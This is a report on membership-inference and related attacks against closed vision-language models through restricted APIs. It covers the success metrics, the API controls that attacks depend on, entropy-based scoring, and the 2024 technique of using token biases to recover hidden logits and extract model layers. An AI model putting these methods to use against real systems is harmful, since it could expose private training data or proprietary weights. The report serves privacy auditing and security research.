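# Inference attacks on closed multimodal models: what an attacker can learn through a restricted API

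## What inference attacks are and how their success is measured

An inference attack tries to learn about the data behind a machine-learning model from the model's behavior. The best-studied kind is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given item, such as a photograph or a page of text, was in the model's training data. An item that was in the training data is called a member, and any other item is a non-member. This report covers closed multimodal models. Multimodal models take in or produce more than one kind of data, mainly images and text. A model is closed when the company keeps the training data and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) private, and outsiders can use the model only through an app or an API, a programming interface that accepts a request and returns an answer.

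People run the same tests for different reasons, and the word "attack" suits some of those reasons better than others. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, were concerned with attackers seeking private information. If a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with some disease, anyone who can show that a particular record was in the training data learns that patient's diagnosis. Rights holders want to know whether a company trained on their work. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, ran such a test on book excerpts and reported strong evidence that OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on copyrighted books. Auditors use membership inference as a general measure of leakage, and the US standards institute NIST and the British data-protection regulator ICO both consider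 it a possible breach of confidentiality, according to Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*.

### How a vision-language model is built and trained

Most vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. A projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors, called image tokens, together with the user's question and produces an answer one text token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design, in which each image token that reaches the language model covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels.

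Training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the correct text. Shapourian and colleagues explain that developers mask image tokens out of the loss because the model only has to produce text. Any trace a picture leaves in the language model therefore comes through the text paired with it in training. This is a problem for an attacker who has only the picture, and it can be a problem even for one who has the original caption, since the developer may have replaced it. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, used a specialised model to write fuller captions for its web images before training on them.

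Developers train the parts in stages and may introduce an image at any of them. For Qwen3-VL, a family of models with public weights, the Qwen Team started with an existing vision encoder that had already been trained on other images. The team then trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material. Next, it trained all the parts together on roughly two trillion tokens, and on another 100 billion weighted towards long videos and documents. Post-training came last and consisted of fine-tuning on worked examples, distillation from stronger models, and reinforcement learning. Some developers instead add images during the language model's initial training.

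How easily an attacker can detect a piece of data depends on the stage at which the model was trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) targets instruction tuning, the late stage that teaches a model to converse about an image, because the datasets are small and curated and the training is recent. At that stage, LLaVA, an open research model, was trained on 158,000 image-text conversations, with one to three passes over the data. A photograph in a trillion-token pretraining mix is much harder to detect, and an outsider testing a closed model usually cannot tell which case applies.

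### Membership inference as a test

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game. A challenger draws a training set from some population, trains a model on it, and flips a coin to decide whether to pick an item from the training set or a fresh item from the same population. The adversary receives the item, may query the model, and has to guess whether the item was in the training set. Both kinds of item must come from the same population because, if members and non-members differed in some other way, the adversary could win without querying the model.

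In practice the adversary computes a score for the item and says "member" when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the loss itself. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $q$ about an image $v$, it is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, q, v)$$

Training lowers the loss on the training items, so members tend to have a lower loss than comparable non-members. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) used this difference in an attack it calls a threshold adversary, which labels any item with a loss below a cut-off as a member. The difference is largest in an overfitted model, one that does much better on its training data than on new data from the same source.

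Large models get little chance to overfit on any single item because, as Shi and colleagues point out, each item typically appears only once in pretraining. The theory they cite suggests that an item affects the outputs more when it occurs more often or the learning rate is higher, and less when the dataset is larger. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of repetition on small text models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They reported the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the total amount of training held fixed, one pass over a dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, and two passes over half of it gave 0.744. Items that came late in training were also easier to detect than items that came early.

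Results for multimodal models look similar. Hu and colleagues trained a LLaVA model themselves, so they knew which examples were members, and compared its answers with the reference answers for 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The answers for members were slightly closer, giving an AUC of 0.567. This signal is real but is weak evidence about any single image. The members were also tuning data, and pretraining data in a commercial model may leave almost no trace.

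### Shadow models

A low loss is ambiguous evidence that an item was in the training data, because a stock phrase, or a plain photo of a cat with the caption "a cat", gets a low loss either way. Ideally, the adversary would know how the same model would have behaved without the item.

Shokri and colleagues approximated this with shadow models, which imitate the target. The attacker trains them on similar data and so knows which records are members. They recorded the shadow models' outputs on members and non-members, trained a classifier to tell the two apart, and applied it to the target's outputs. On models trained on 10,000 retail records, the median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's. The services hid their training methods, but this did not matter much because the attackers could pay the same service to build the shadow models.

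Later versions test each item separately. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues trains many models with the item and many without it, fits a bell curve to the item's losses in each group, and checks which curve better fits the target model's loss on the item. It is much stronger than a plain threshold when few false positives are acceptable, but it requires much more computation.

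Nobody can train shadow models this way for a commercial vision-language model. Ko, Jin and colleagues, in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*, note that a single training run of CLIP, an early model that matches images to captions, takes 18 days on hundreds of advanced GPUs. Hayes and colleagues settled on 128 shadow models per attack. At CLIP's pace, training that many would take the same machines more than six years, and a model like CLIP now serves as only one component, the vision encoder, of a larger model. Newer attacks need far fewer shadow models, but *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still identifies the need to retrain comparable models as the main obstacle to routine large-scale audits. Even with enough money, the attacker would not know the training recipe or the data, and could not order a second copy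 of the model trained on data of their own choosing, as Shokri's group could.

Outsiders who cannot run the full procedure may not be missing a decisive advantage. Hayes and colleagues ran it, training more than 4,000 text models of up to a billion parameters, and the AUC still stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. They regard their result as an upper bound on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in that setting.

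### Related attacks

Several other attacks have the same flavour:

- Set-level inference asks whether a whole group of items was in the training data, by pooling the evidence from each; Hu and colleagues give the example of a patient with a series of X-rays.
- Attribute inference tries to fill in an unknown fact about a person, such as a diagnosis, from facts the attacker already has.
- Property inference concerns the dataset as a whole, for instance whether the machines that produced a set of training logs had a particular security patch.
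- Extraction gets the model to reproduce training content in its output.
- Inference about data connected after training targets material that the model receives only when someone uses it, such as a photo in a user's account or a file in a company's search index.

Success at one kind of inference attack does not imply success at another. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 items that their membership inference attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data. Of these, 713 were in it, but a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of them would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

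### What the attacker can see

An attacker may have one of three levels of access to a model. With the weights, the attacker can compute anything the model computes, including its internal activations. With probability access, the attacker sees the generated text and some or all of the token probabilities, which APIs return as logarithms ("logprobs"). With text-only access, the attacker sees only the generated text. *DistractMIA* (2026) notes that commercial systems often offer only text-only access.

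Papers use "black-box" for different kinds of access. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) uses "gray-box" for access to probabilities and "black-box" for access to text only. *Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing* (2025) makes essentially the same distinction. But Shi and colleagues call their access "black-box" even though they read the probability of every token, and *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) defines the term the same way. In the work of Ko and colleagues, the "black-box" attacker receives the feature vectors that CLIP computes for the image and the caption. An attack that succeeds in a "black-box" setting may therefore depend on outputs that a given API never returns.

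### Counting hits and false accusations

Suppose someone tests an attack on 100 members and 100 non-members, and it flags 40 of the members and 5 of the non-members. The true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, here 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags, here 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are members, here 40 of 45, or 89%.

That last figure depends on the test set being half members. In a pool where members are rare, the two rates can stay the same while precision collapses:

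| Members in the pool | Non-members in the pool | Correct accusations | False accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| 100 | 900 | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 40 | 495 | 7% |
| 100 | 99,900 | 40 | 4,995 | 0.8% |

In general, if a fraction $p$ of the candidates are members, and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

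Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, argued early on for judging attacks by precision in such skewed pools. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) defends the balanced pool with the case of an attacker who knows that someone took part in one of two medical studies, but not which. An author who knows that her book is in a widely copied collection also starts with better odds than one in a thousand. For a photograph taken from the web, though, the fraction $p$ is usually unknown, and there is little reason to assume it is near one half.

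Averages can hide the same problem. Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss attack on an image classifier and got 60% accuracy on a balanced set. Among the 1% of items with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. It was right every time among the 1% with the highest loss, so it could reliably identify non-members but not members. AUC can also understate an attack's success. An attack that identifies 0.1% of the members with certainty and guesses about all other items has an AUC of about 0.51. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Work on language and vision-language models often uses 1% or 5%.

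A real attacker also has to choose the threshold without knowing who the members are. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who used 256 shadow models to set the threshold, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Against image classifiers trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033%. Precision averaged 91% when one in ten candidates was a member and 67% when one in a hundred was, and it varied widely from model to model. Someone attacking a closed multimodal model has to set the threshold without any shadow models.

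In their critical review, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer ask for a precision of at least 95% before an accusation counts as reliable, so that the accused party cannot plausibly deny it. If 1% of a pool are members and an attack catches 40% of them, it reaches that precision only if its false-positive rate is no more than about one in 4,700 non-members. One of the image sets that Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) built for *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* has 592 images, half of them non-members. A single false positive in that set gives a rate of 0.34%, about sixteen times too high, and even zero false positives among the 296 non-members would not be enough to show that the true rate is low enough.

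## What closed APIs return and let callers control

A published attack works on a commercial model only if the API returns the outputs the attack scores and accepts the settings it varies. The available outputs and settings changed a good deal in 2025 and 2026, mostly because companies removed some of them.

### The controls and who offers them

A language model gives every possible next token $i$ a raw score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

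$$P_i = \frac{\exp\left((z_i + b_i)/T\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((z_j + b_j)/T\right)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. With only two candidate tokens, scored 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 88% at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. The $b_i$ are token biases, numbers that a caller adds to the scores of chosen tokens. Callers can also use them to work out probabilities that the API does not list, as the next section explains. Another setting, top_p, restricts the choice to the most likely tokens.

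Some APIs let the caller write the first words of the model's answer, called a prefill, and the model continues from there. Most current models reason in text before they answer, and the provider decides how much of that text to show.

| | OpenAI models that always reason (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol) | OpenAI models with reasoning switched off (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Recent Gemini models |
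|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of output tokens | No | Yes | None listed | Not on Gemini 3; none announced for Gemini 4 |
| Probabilities of input tokens | No | No | None listed | None documented |
| Temperature | No | Yes | No | No |
| Token bias | Not in the guide | Not in the guide | None listed | None documented |
| Started answer | Not in the guide | Not in the guide | No | No |
| Raw reasoning | Summaries only | No reasoning to show | Summaries only | Hidden |
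| Dated version | No | No | No date in the name | No |

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, callers have to remove temperature, top_p and any request for log probabilities unless they turn reasoning off by setting "reasoning effort" to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they never give callers these controls. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have one. OpenAI recommends Terra for visual work, so an outsider can apparently still get token probabilities from at least one current closed multimodal model.

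The restriction on temperature is older than GPT-6. Developers in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that GPT-5 accepted only the default value, and one noted that OpenAI's other reasoning models behaved the same way. OpenAI later partly lifted the restriction. GPT-5.4 allows temperature, top_p and log probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none", according to OpenAI documentation quoted by the developer henry-fung in *feat(openai/azure): enable temperature when reasoning_effort=none for…*.

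Requests for log probabilities have sometimes failed even when officially allowed. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer ran the same calls on four models, and all four returned the log probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives per position, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when the developer requested two or more. Someone else later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI returns log probabilities for the output text but not for the caller's prompt.

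*Using GPT-6* does not mention token bias or started answers. One developer in the temperature thread posted code that set token biases on gpt-5-chat-latest, a model without reasoning, but OpenAI announced that it would shut that model down on 23 July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the old Completions endpoint, which continued whatever text the caller sent, as unsupported. Callers can still use the structured outputs feature to force the form of an answer, such as a bare yes or no. They then learn which answer the model gave but not how close it came to giving the other one.

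Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the API returns an error if a caller tries to switch reasoning off or supplies the start of the model's answer. Anthropic also tells callers to omit the sampling settings temperature, top_p and top_k. On the preceding version, Fable 5.1, any non-default temperature or top_p returns an error, according to LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many providers' models. The restriction goes back at least to Claude Opus 4.7, where a developer described it in spring 2026 in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* Anthropic's list of baseline settings for Fable 5.2 includes neither log probabilities nor token bias.

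Google added log probabilities and then withdrew them. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Developers reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that they worked on the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until requests for them began to fail in 2026. When the user J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that it was working as intended and that log probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". Google's release notes for the Gemini 4 models do not mention their return.

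Google withdrew the other Gemini controls at about the same time. It deprecated temperature, top_p and top_k on 21 July (Google, 2026). Google's *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a Japanese page on model settings, lists all three as unsupported on the latest general-use models, along with penalties on repeated words and the option to get several candidate answers from one request. Callers can also no longer write the start of the model's answer, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's notices.

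Gemini Decision 1, which Google released in November 2026, may partly reverse this. It makes what Google calls "calibrated" yes-or-no and multiple-choice decisions about images and other inputs. The announcement does not specify whether a decision comes with a probability. If decisions do include probabilities, attackers would have a numeric score again, but only for Decision 1, whose training data may differ from that of the Gemini chat models.

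### What the attacks assume

Hu and colleagues (2025) developed an attack that compares a model's answers at different temperatures, and justified it by saying most commercial models let users set the temperature. Users can no longer do so on the leading models from these three companies, but they still can on OpenAI's smaller models with reasoning off and on some older ones such as GPT-4.1.

The other families of attack fare as follows:

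| Attack family | What it needs | Which current APIs supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a known caption or answer | The probability of each word in a text that the attacker supplies | None of the models above |
| Scores from the model's own answer | Probabilities of output tokens, often with alternatives | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off |
| Answers at different temperatures | A temperature the caller can set | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off |
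| Repeated answers to one question | Text, some randomness and an unchanged model | All three companies, though the leading models fix the temperature |
| Answers to altered images | Text, and image processing that preserves the alteration | All three companies, subject to resizing |
| Continuation of a training text | A started answer, or a model that will continue text on request | Requests in the prompt: all three companies. Started answers: none documented |
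| Comparison of image and caption vectors | The feature vectors themselves | Google's Gemini Embedding 2 |
| Shadow models | A way to train comparable models | None |

API restrictions most hinder attacks that measure the loss of a known caption. An API could supply the caption's word probabilities by reporting them for input text, or by letting the caller start the answer with the caption's first few words and read the probability of the next one. Terra gives probabilities only for the words it chose itself and for the alternatives at those positions. If its description of a photograph departs from the caption at the third word, the probabilities after that depend on Terra's wording instead of the caption's.

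Ko and colleagues' attack uses feature vectors, which chat models never return. It could still be run on Google's Gemini Embedding 2, a commercial model that places text, images, video and audio in a single vector space and returns the vectors. The results would be evidence about that model's training data, but an outsider cannot know how much of that data it shares with Google's chat models.

Shadow models were already too expensive to train. OpenAI also does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra, so an attacker cannot fine-tune a copy on known examples and observe how its answers change.

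All of these APIs still return text. Text-only attacks depend on asking many questions and comparing the answers, and several features of the APIs make that comparison less reliable.

### Hidden reasoning

When a model reasons first, its answer $y$ depends on the reasoning $r$ as well as on the question $q$ and the image $v$. The probability of the answer is then an average over every line of reasoning the model might have followed:

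$$P(y \mid q, v) = \sum_r P(r \mid q, v)\, P(y \mid r, q, v)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to give the word "heron" a probability of 90% in half of its runs and 20% in the other half. The overall probability is 55%, but no single run produces that figure. Even if an API returned log probabilities with reasoning on, the caller would get 90% or 20% and would not know which line of reasoning produced it.

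The caller cannot see the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI offers summaries of it, and Anthropic returns a summary only if the caller asks for one. Gemini 3 returns encrypted "thought signatures", which carry the reasoning from one call to the next without revealing it, according to C# Corner's *Google Rolls Out Major Gemini API Updates for Gemini 3*. A summary is new text, so an attacker cannot use its wording as a sample of the original reasoning.

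An attacker can estimate the overall 55% by repeating the call, but after 100 calls the standard error is still about five percentage points. That makes small differences hard to detect, and in the LLaVA experiment described earlier, the answers to members and non-members barely differed. Short test questions are also less convenient on Claude Fable 5.2 because its reasoning counts towards the output limit. Anthropic warns that a request with a small limit can run out before the model writes any of its answer. Telling the model not to deliberate may not help, since this failed to stop the reasoning at medium effort and above in Anthropic's testing.

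### Image resizing

The provider's software processes an attacker's uploaded file before the model receives it. OpenAI bills images as tokens, and its API has a "detail" setting with the values "low", "high", "original" and "auto". The default, "auto", leaves the choice to OpenAI. The levels also depend on the selected model's "image profile", so the same setting can mean different processing on different models. Google introduced a similar control over media processing with Gemini 3 (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*).

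Resizing an image can greatly change how many tokens the model receives. In a model built like ZAYA1-VL, where each image token covers 28 by 28 pixels, a photograph 1,120 pixels square becomes 1,600 tokens, but only 400 if the provider first shrinks it to 560 pixels square. A model trained on the larger version may respond differently to the smaller one, and the attacker does not know which version the developer used in training.

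Resizing most affects attacks that alter an image and compare the answers, because shrinking the image can blur away a small alteration. The model then gives much the same answer to both versions, and the attacker may wrongly conclude that the alteration doesn't affect the model's answer. Fixing the detail level and uploading images of one size removes some of the uncertainty, but does not help if the provider changes its resizing software during the experiment.

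### Silent updates and retired models

An experiment may take days, and its answers are comparable only if they all came from the same model. OpenAI usually addresses this with snapshots, dated versions that let callers keep a model's behavior consistent. It lists dated versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, but the only snapshot of GPT-6 Astra is the undated "gpt-6-astra". Anthropic's "claude-fable-5-2" has no date either. A caller cannot tell from an undated name whether the company is changing the model behind it.

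Google goes further and redirects old model names to new models. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October. It released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and will start sending requests for it to Gemini 4 Carbon nine weeks later, on 15 December, according to Releasebot.

Redirected requests return no error, so an attacker's script would keep collecting answers from a model that may have different training data. If the script had tested all the members before the switch and all the non-members after it, a difference between the two models could look like evidence of membership. Testing members and non-members in random order avoids this mistake. Repeating the same few questions every day can reveal a change, but not whether it was in the model, the image processing or a filter.

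When a provider redirects requests to another model, callers can also lose an output that an attack needs. J_Kvt had found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log probabilities. On 1 December, Google began sending Gemini API requests for that model to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, part of a generation that no longer returns log probabilities. Vertex AI may follow a different schedule.

OpenAI shuts down old models. It has announced end dates of 11 December 2026 for GPT-5 and o3, and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. GPT-4 Vision Preview, an early model that could read images, was scheduled to shut down in December 2024. After a shutdown, outsiders cannot repeat a published attack on the model or try a better one. A photographer who suspects that the model was trained on her work can examine only saved answers.

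### The providers' reasons

The companies explain few of these changes, and none of the explanations in these documents concerns the privacy of training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide lists the settings callers should remove but gives no reason. Developers in the temperature thread guessed that OpenAI wanted to keep the reasoning stable, but nobody from the company confirmed it. Anthropic's migration guide recommends replacing started answers with instructions in the system prompt, which apply to the whole conversation, but doesn't explain why Anthropic rejects started answers. Anthropic also has a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction", so it evidently wants to keep the raw reasoning hidden, but the guide doesn't explain why.

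Google has said a little more about its API decisions. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary asked why a newer Google API lacked log probabilities and was told that Google had "streamlined" it. Google's *Gemini 3 デベロッパー ガイド*, the Japanese edition of its developer guide, says that tuning temperature often helped with earlier models but strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 at the default of 1.0. Google cited the need to maintain capacity when it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026.

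Providers may also have motives other than privacy. A competitor could use token probabilities and raw reasoning to train a copy of the model, and settings that work badly with reasoning create support problems. Privacy explains OpenAI's choices poorly, because OpenAI restored log probabilities on some models after GPT-5 and still allows them on Terra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna with reasoning off. OpenAI could therefore extend or withdraw this access for reasons unrelated to inference attacks.

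## Attacks that use token probabilities

An attacker who can still get token probabilities, for example from GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning off, can measure how likely the model was to write each word of its output. Researchers have used these measurements in attacks on text models for years. Attacks involving images need an extra step because a photograph does not come with words to score.

### Finding something to score

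When the item under test is a text, the attacker already knows every token in it, so they can look up the probability that the model gave to each token after the first, given the tokens before it.

The language model receives an image as a sequence of vectors. At each of those positions, it still computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but the next item is another vector rather than a token, so there is no correct next token whose probability an attacker could look up.

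Li and colleagues have the model write the missing text. The attacker first sends the image with a fixed instruction, such as "Describe this image in detail", and saves the description. The attacker then sends the image, instruction and description back as a single input and records the model's probabilities at every position. Finally, the attacker computes a score from these probabilities and compares it with a threshold. Li and colleagues expect a model to be more confident when it describes an image it was trained on. Each word of the description depends on the image before it, so some of that extra confidence should show up in the probabilities for the text.

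An attacker cannot use the second pass on the leading closed APIs, because those APIs do not report probabilities for input tokens. The attacker can still use the probabilities returned with the description as the model writes it, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-4, but does not get probabilities for the image and instruction tokens.

### Perplexity, Min-K% and MaxRényi-K%

Write $P(y_i)$ for the probability of the $i$-th token of a text, given the image, the instruction and the tokens before it. Perplexity is the loss averaged over the $n$ tokens and then exponentiated:

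$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i)\right)$$

Members should have a lower perplexity. Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues introduced for text, looks only at the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unfamiliar text contains a few words that the model did not expect. If $S_K$ is the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities,

$$\text{Min-K\%} = \frac{1}{|S_K|}\sum_{i \in S_K} \log P(y_i)$$

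and members should score higher. For a four-token text with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the perplexity is 2.30. Min-25% uses only the last token and is log 0.1, or −2.30.

Both scores need to know which token came next. MaxRényi-K%, the score that Li and colleagues propose, does not. It uses the Rényi entropy, which measures how spread out a whole distribution $p$ is:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_j p_j^{\alpha}$$

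A smaller order $\alpha$ gives unlikely tokens more weight. At $\alpha = 1$ the Rényi entropy becomes the Shannon entropy, and at infinity it becomes minus the logarithm of the largest probability. MaxRényi-K% averages the entropy over the K% of positions where it is highest, and members of the training set should score lower than non-members. With K = 100 it averages over all positions, and with K = 0 it takes the single highest value.

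Suppose that after "a grey" a model gives "heron" a probability of 64%, "bird" 16%, "crane" 9%, two other words 4% each and three more 1% each. At order 0.5 the entropy is twice the logarithm of the sum of the square roots:

$$H_{0.5} = 2 \log(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2 \log 2.2 \approx 1.58$$

The entropy would be 0 if the model gave "heron" a probability of 1, and 2.08 if it gave all eight words equal probability.

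If the model always generates its most likely token, the Rényi entropy of infinite order at each position equals the negative log-probability of that token. MaxRényi-100% at this order then equals the logarithm of the perplexity.

### The VL-MIA test sets

To test these scores, Li and colleagues built a group of datasets called VL-MIA around three open models: LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA-Adapter v2.

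- The Flickr set has 600 images. The members come from MS COCO, a public collection of Flickr photographs that occurs in the training data of all three models. The non-members are photographs uploaded to Flickr from January 2024 onwards, after the models' release.
- The DALL-E set has 592 images. The members are web images from the three models' shared pretraining data. For each one, the image generator DALL-E 2 made a non-member from the member's caption.
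- The text sets have 600 items each. The members are answers from the models' instruction-tuning data, and the non-members are GPT-4's answers or captions for comparable images.

In each case the two groups differ in date or origin as well as in whether the model was trained on them, so an attack can do well without detecting membership. The researchers also made synthetic images, random grids of shapes or characters, which others can split at random and use for fine-tuning.

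On LLaVA-1.5 and the Flickr set, MaxRényi-100% at order 0.5 gave an AUC of 0.713 from the description alone and 0.728 with the instruction's positions added, so a closed API would weaken the attack only slightly. On the DALL-E set, MaxRényi-10% at order 2 reached 0.707 from the image positions, which a closed API hides, but only 0.553 from the description.

Longer descriptions improved the attack, up to about 128 tokens. Blurring the member images or heavily compressing them as JPEGs weakened the attack more than changing their brightness did, so it may work less well for a photographer who has only a recompressed copy.

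An attack with an AUC just above 0.7 gives only weak evidence about any one photograph. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later run of MaxRényi-100% on LLaVA-1.5 and the Flickr set, in which the AUC was 0.723 and the attack identified 22.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, only about 4% of the photographs flagged at that threshold would be members.

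The same scores worked much better on text from the tuning stage. Perplexity reached an AUC of 0.988 on 64-word answers from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data, although GPT-4 wrote those answers and its style may have made them easy to tell apart. On Wikipedia passages from the underlying language model's pretraining, perplexity reached only 0.505 to 0.582. Li and colleagues suggest that scores based on a particular next token work best when the model was trained on the text recently, and that entropy stays more reliable after a lot of further training. An attacker on a closed API can use neither kind of score, because both require probabilities for text that the attacker supplies, which the API does not return.

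### Guessing the hidden probabilities

Entropy is hard to compute through an API because the formula uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and APIs that return probabilities return only the top few, typically 5 or 20.

In the heron example, an attacker who sees the top five tokens knows that 3% of the probability is missing but not where it went. Li and colleagues assumed a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and spread the missing probability evenly over the 31,995 hidden ones. At the other extreme, a single token could hold all 3%. No hidden token can be more likely than the least likely visible one, which limits how uneven the split can be. The table shows the results of both guesses, assuming that the eight words carry all the probability.

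| Order | True entropy | Missing 3% on one token | Missing 3% spread over 31,995 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.46 | 6.99 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Infinity | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At order 0.5, the even spread gives more than four times the true value. If $N$ tokens share a probability of $m$ equally, they add $\sqrt{mN}$ to the sum of square roots. Here they add about 31, while the five visible tokens add 1.9. Showing 20 tokens instead of 5 would still leave a large error. Even if only 0.1% of the probability were missing, spreading it over 31,980 tokens would add 5.7, more than twice as much as all eight words together.

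The assumed vocabulary is also too small. It is the same size as that of LLaMA, an open model, but GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). With that figure, the even spread gives 8.07.

These errors don't necessarily ruin the AUC, which depends only on how the images rank. When the guessed part makes up most of the score, the score mostly reflects how much probability fell outside the visible list, and assuming too small a vocabulary lowers every image's score by a similar amount. The ranking gets worse when the hidden probability is spread differently at different positions. Two positions that each hide 3% of the probability get the same contribution from the guess, even if one hides three plausible words and the other thousands of implausible ones.

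Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, simulated an API that shows 20 values and filled in the hidden ones differently. They set every hidden raw score to the smallest visible one, which is an upper bound. This would not work for entropy, since the resulting probabilities would have to be rescaled to add up to one, but it worked for feeding the scores to simple classifiers. They asked three open vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object and used the scores for the one-word answer to predict other facts about the image. Predictions from the top 20 scores were still better than chance, and the scores for "yes" and "no" alone carried information about how much noise was in the image.

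This result complicates membership tests, although the experiment was not one itself. Token probabilities depend on the content and quality of an image whether or not the model trained on it. If the members in a test set are noisier or more heavily compressed than the non-members, a probability score may reflect that difference.

### How callers used to recover hidden probabilities

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that if an API returned the top few log probabilities and let callers set token biases, callers could learn far more than the listed values. A caller could raise a hidden token's score by a known amount until the token appeared in the list, then correct for that amount. OpenAI's API at the time accepted biases for up to 300 tokens per request.

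The group used the recovered values to extract the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. A membership attacker could have used the same values to compute an entropy without assuming anything about the tail.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) studied the same weakness in parallel in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. A model's final layer turns perhaps a few thousand numbers into scores for the entire vocabulary, so the scores cannot vary independently, and a caller who has learned the pattern can reconstruct a full output efficiently. They argued that the benefits to customers, such as detecting a silent model update, outweighed the harm to providers. They also warned that the more effective defences tend to interfere with permitted uses such as token bias.

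After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to OpenAI and Google, both companies changed their APIs in ways that made it impossible or more expensive. The changes protected the models, and any protection for the training data was a side effect.

### Two studies of GPT-4 with opposite results

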